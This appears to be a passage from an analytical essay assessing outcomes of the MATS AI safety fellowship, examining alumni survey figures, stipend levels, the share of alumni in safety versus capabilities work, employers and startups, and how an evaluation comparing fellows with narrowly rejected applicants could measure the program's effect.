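MATS originally reported that 7% of respondents, or five people, worked on capabilities. It then found that two of the five had not completed the program before Winter 2023-24, so they were outside the survey's scope. Two of the other three had first answered in September 2024, too late for the data behind the statistics, which left one person out of 72. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd calculates that adding the two late respondents would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%. He argues that this would also be misleading, because several other alumni replied just as late.

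The correction is reasonable, but it makes the figure look more precise than it is. With one person known to work on capabilities and 84 people unaccounted for, the share working on capabilities could have been anywhere from under 1% to about 54%.

### Jobs, publications and missing connections

About 39 respondents (54%) had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. MATS doesn't report how many gave details, but even if all 39 did, only about 25 people, or a third of all respondents, had accepted a job this way. Some of the others were in doctoral programs or had research grants.

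Nearly half (49%) said MATS had improved their research or technical skills in a way that helped with these applications, and 38% cited "legible career capital", meaning evidence of ability that an employer can recognize. Only 8% said MATS had not contributed to their progress.

By the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the program. That share includes LessWrong posts, the most common type of publication, which 45% had written, so it is not comparable with the counts of papers.

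MATS had introduced 63% of surveyed alumni to a research collaborator and 54% to a mentor or adviser, though 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. Even so, 46% said more connections to collaborators would help them, and 39% wanted job recommendations. MATS had held a career fair at each of the last four programs and concluded that it could do more. One respondent had spent years applying for every AI safety position that fit their circumstances and had found short-term grants too stressful.

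Many respondents planned academic careers or were considering government and policy work. One was about to pause a doctorate to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Hubinger had moved there from MIRI.

### What alumni valued, and what they regretted

Alumni rated their peers slightly above their mentors. Asked about each part of the program, 82% said their peers had provided a significant share of its value or were the most valuable part, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The most helpful mentors included several safety researchers at leading AI companies, while the less helpful ones generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

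MATS also asked how little money people would have accepted, and 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The program had already used answers like these to set its stipend. According to Kidd, it cut the stipend from $50 to $40 an hour before Summer 2023 to support more fellows, then to $30 before the next cohort after finding that 85% of alumni would accept that amount.

The two accounts of the Summer 2023 stipend differ. In its survey report, MATS gives the stipend as $4,800 a month, which is $30 an hour for a 160-hour month. Kidd's figure of $40 an hour would come to $6,400 a month.

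Asking alumni is also a poor way to find out whom a lower stipend would exclude, because everyone who answered had been able to afford to take part on the pay MATS offered at the time. Kidd has defended paying less than technology internships on the grounds that accepting lower pay is a sign that someone cares about the work, but it may also be a sign that they have savings. The Winter 2027 stipend is $1,600 a week, which brings the rate back to $40 an hour for a 40-hour week.

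MATS asked alumni whether the program had harmed any of their career outcomes, and many said no. Most complaints were about what they could have done instead. One said they would probably have spent more time learning to code, and another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job with harder technical problems. A doctoral student said leaving for an unrelated project had slightly strained their relationship with their supervisor. Someone else wished they had waited a year, because they had since learned more machine learning and worried that MATS would be less likely to admit them a second time.

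One person described the whole experience as slightly negative. It made them feel they didn't belong in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement, although they did not blame MATS alone. Such answers are probably underrepresented, because people who felt unwelcome were less likely to fill in the survey.

### From the survey to the 80% figure

MATS said in its call for the Winter 2026 cohort that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Dhan repeated the figure in a notice for Summer 2026, as did MATS in its June 2026 notice for the autumn cohort. In another version of the Summer 2026 call, MATS applied the figure to alumni in general, without the cutoff.

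The cutoff matters because recent alumni may still be on a MATS extension. A fellow who finished the main program in August 2025 and extended for 12 months could have received a MATS stipend until about September 2026. That fellow would be working full-time on AI safety before anyone outside MATS had decided to pay for the work. Alumni from before 2025 should have finished their extensions by the time MATS first made the claim. The figure is unrelated to MATS's acceptance rate of roughly 80% for extension applicants.

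After the 2024 survey, Kidd said that MATS was separately researching where each alumnus worked, since this information was usually public. An unconfirmed breakdown from late 2025, attributed to him, may be the result. It reportedly used the public profiles of 242 out of 292 alumni and put about 10% in capabilities work. The total of 292 is plausible because the cohorts up to Summer 2024 add up to about 307 places, and some people took part twice.

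If the 80% refers to the 242 people with profiles, the same calculation as before gives these ranges.

| | 2024 survey | Late 2025 breakdown (unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni covered | 72 of about 156 | 242 of 292 |
| Share in AI safety among those covered | 78% | about 80% |
| Possible share among all alumni | 36% to 90% | 66% to 84% |
| Share in capabilities among those covered | 1.4% | about 10% |
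| Possible share among all alumni | under 1% to 54% | 8% to 25% |

On these numbers, at least two-thirds of pre-2025 alumni were working in AI safety, even if none of the 50 missing alumni were. This is much stronger evidence than the survey provides, if MATS classified people sensibly. Its announcements don't define "AI safety/security", so outsiders can't check how it classified someone with a general engineering job at an AI company or a doctorate only partly about safety.

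MATS has also given a lower figure of 75% for alumni from before 2026. If 80% of the 292 earlier alumni still worked in the field, and the total was the 446 that MATS reported around the turn of 2026, then about 66% of the newer alumni did. This estimate is rough, because the total is uncertain and some earlier alumni may have left the field since. A lower share among newer alumni would not be surprising, because they have had less time to find a job.

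The unsigned *Where do MATS alumni go?* covers another alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 responses, but its text conflicts with its tables. The text gives the share of respondents working at AI safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more, while the table shows at least 83% for every cohort. The text also ranks skills below connections and credentials as a benefit of MATS, although skills come first in the accompanying list. Until MATS or a named researcher publishes the results, they are too unreliable to confirm or correct the earlier 80% figure.

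### How many work on capabilities

The 10% in capabilities work is much higher than the survey's 1.4%, but alumni did not necessarily change careers in between. If 10% of the 156 alumni in the survey's scope already worked on capabilities, that would be about 16 people, only three of whom answered. Alumni in capabilities work may be less willing to tell MATS about it, but a search of public profiles would still find many of them. Some alumni may also have moved into capabilities after 2024. In a later forum discussion, MATS put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs at 8 to 1, which matches 80% and 10%.

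Any such ratio depends on how MATS separates safety work from capabilities work. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers wanted to use to steer models toward what people intended. It also made the models useful enough to become popular products, which encouraged companies to build more powerful ones.

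If Kidd is right, the 10% mostly measures job descriptions, because it leaves out safety researchers whose work also makes a company's models easier to sell. In the 2024 survey, alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally described their work as alignment or control, though some also selected capabilities.

Someone who thinks the leading AI companies are themselves the danger would instead want to know what share of alumni work there in any role. A reader asked for this figure after MATS published the survey, and MATS replied that it would share its research on employers separately. Its announcements since then have named the companies but haven't given a number for each.

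### Employers and new organizations

In its Winter 2026 call, MATS said more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, including how long a task they can complete without help. Since 80% of 292 is about 234, many of the 200 must work for employers MATS didn't name. Otherwise few of the 234 could be academics or independent researchers, but independent researchers alone made up 29% of the respondents in 2024.

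Some alumni have moved several times. Larsen continued his MATS work at MIRI, left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization, and later joined the AI Futures Project. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Alumni*, a partial copy of MATS's alumni page from March 2026, lists Nina Panickssery at Anthropic. It lists Robert Krzyzanowski under Poseidon Research, but the biography below his name still calls him an independent researcher. Relying on that biography would put him in the wrong category, and other public profiles can cause the same error.

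MATS also says that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have co-founded active AI safety startups. Out of 292 alumni, that would be about 29 people, but perhaps fewer startups, since some may have founded one together. The examples in MATS's calls include Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Atla AI, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. The 10% figure leaves out startups that have closed, so it can't show how often alumni who start an organization succeed.

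Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who use them, is the best example of what a new organization can add. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a former fellow. In the Summer 2026 call, MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If he is right, MATS is partly responsible for Apollo's research and for the jobs it created, some of which went to other alumni. One founder can therefore raise both of MATS's headline figures, the 10% by starting an organization and the 80% by hiring other alumni.

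Hobbhahn knows better than anyone how he came to start Apollo, so his statement deserves more weight than an ordinary testimonial. But he is also a MATS mentor, and he can't know whether someone else would have used the same funding and staff to build a similar organization.

Jesse Hoogland makes a more modest claim about Timaeus, the organization he leads. He thought its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS had sped it up by more than a year. That is still a large benefit, and the claim is more believable because several researchers were already interested in the same ideas.

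### What would have happened without MATS

The 2024 survey has the most detailed evidence of this kind. When MATS asked about publications, 78% of respondents (coincidentally the same as the share working in alignment) said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Someone who thought a paper had a 70% chance of appearing anyway could honestly answer "possibly", and MATS doesn't report how many people chose each answer. In addition, 10% said the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the quality much higher.

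Some respondents seem to have found these questions hard to answer. One who had organized two conferences reported that they probably would not have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. These answers can't all be true of one event, although they might describe different parts of the work. Larsen estimates that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have by studying alone.

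These answers are good evidence of how alumni think MATS helped them, such as by introducing them to collaborators, but poor evidence of how much it helped, because nobody can observe the careers they would have had without it. Alumni who credit MATS with their success may also be more willing to fill in its surveys.

The 30% who would have worked without a stipend make the question harder. People willing to do research unpaid are the sort who might have entered the field without MATS. But they may have been willing to work unpaid because they expected to learn things they couldn't learn elsewhere.

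Kidd's own argument relies less on changing anyone's career. In a comment on the research firm Arb's outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, he said MATS emphasizes "acceleration over conversion", or getting people into useful research sooner. He thinks that without MATS, a fellow would realistically apply for a grant, move to a city where many safety researchers work and hope that one of them answers an email, while organizations would still struggle to grow even with more money. He added that fellows with prior experience in AI safety research generally believed MATS was much better than their other options, or had been critical for finding collaborators or co-founders.

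If a program brings people into the field early, the research it adds is the number of people multiplied by the years each one saves. If it recruits people who would never have joined, the research it adds is the number of recruits multiplied by the years left in which their work can make a difference. Suppose MATS speeds up 100 people by half a year, adding 50 years of research. Ten new recruits would add as much in five years. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 2033 was a decent central estimate for AGI, which would give ten people recruited in 2026 about seven years each, or 70 in total. If AGI arrived in 2029 instead, they would add about 30 years, less than the 50 gained by speeding people up.

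These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who expects powerful AI soon would care so much about speed. To estimate its own effect on speed, MATS would have to measure whether fellows entered the field half a year early, two years early or at the same time as they would have anyway. Its survey results on speed are about publications, so they can't show this.

A fellow's early start is also worth less if somebody else loses a place. MATS has acknowledged that a fellow who doesn't care about reducing existential risk might displace an applicant who does. Likewise, the field gains nothing when an alumnus takes a job that an equally good researcher would otherwise have got.

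Kidd answers that the jobs are hard to fill. In the same interview, he said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that hiring managers had money and clearly needed staff but couldn't find enough people who met their standard. If he is right, some alumni fill positions that would otherwise stay empty. But he also said managers particularly want people who can soon lead projects and supervise others, so his argument is stronger for the best fellows than for a typical one, who may compete with many similar applicants. An evaluator could test the argument by asking managers whom they would have hired if the alumnus had not applied.

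Kidd also says that fellows leave with a reference from a senior researcher, proof that they passed a difficult selection process and, in many cases, a paper. These help employers identify capable people quickly, which has some value even if the fellow learned little. They may also disadvantage equally capable people who did not attend MATS.

### A comparison with rejected applicants

A better way to measure the program's effect would be to follow people who almost got in. Because MATS ranks applicants, an evaluator could compare the last people to receive an offer in each stream with those just below them, looking up where both groups were 18 months later. The evaluator could start with the Summer 2026 waiting list, which *MATS fellow selection* puts at about 63 people, but would have to account for any who later received offers.

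The comparison is convincing only if the two groups were similar to begin with. Applicants near the cutoff probably were, since application data explained little of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A difference in their careers would then more likely come from the program than from ability. Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would be much less useful, because MATS picks people who already look likely to succeed.

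The number of people needed depends on how much difference MATS makes. Suppose 80% of the fellows near the cutoff later worked in AI safety, compared with 70% of those who narrowly missed out. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

people in each group. Since few fellows in any cohort are close to the cutoff, MATS would have to combine many cohorts or work with other programs. But if only 40% of the near misses had entered the field, about 20 people in each group would be enough. A small study could therefore confirm a very large effect, though it couldn't rule out a modest one.

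This method would be less informative about the best fellows. If a few people account for most of the program's impact, as MATS has suggested, they were probably well above the cutoff. They were also the most likely to find another way into the field, so their success doesn't show that MATS made a large difference to them. The comparison would be more useful for deciding whether to add or remove places than whether the program should exist.

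Admitting some qualified applicants by lottery would give stronger evidence, but Kidd has questioned whether the benefits would be large enough, since MATS would have to wait 6 to 18 months for results. He also argues that mentors volunteer their time and expect to choose their own fellows, and that a weaker cohort could do lasting harm if powerful AI is only a few years away. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up people MATS has already rejected, because that wouldn't affect admissions.

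MATS has not published a comparison of either kind, and there appears to be no public independent evaluation of its effect on careers or research. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated the program's impact in detail several times but has not released the results. Those reviews may have been rigorous, and they probably helped persuade the funder to keep giving. But without the methods and data, nobody else can tell whether the funder compared fellows with similar people or mainly reviewed the fellows' achievements.

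Kidd agrees that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by MATS or a grantmaker. He says he would fund an organization to evaluate AI safety projects if he didn't have an obvious conflict of interest. He thinks good evaluators would be hard to find, because they would need to understand AI safety strategy as well as statistics. Evaluators also can't directly observe a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and short-term measures may be misleading.

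That is a fair reason to doubt any single score for how much good MATS does, but a much weaker reason not to check whether fellows get research jobs sooner than applicants who were narrowly rejected. Employment is easy to observe, and recording it doesn't require a theory of AI risk. Kidd says MATS is working on an updated analysis of its impact, and it already has the applications and rankings needed to include this comparison.
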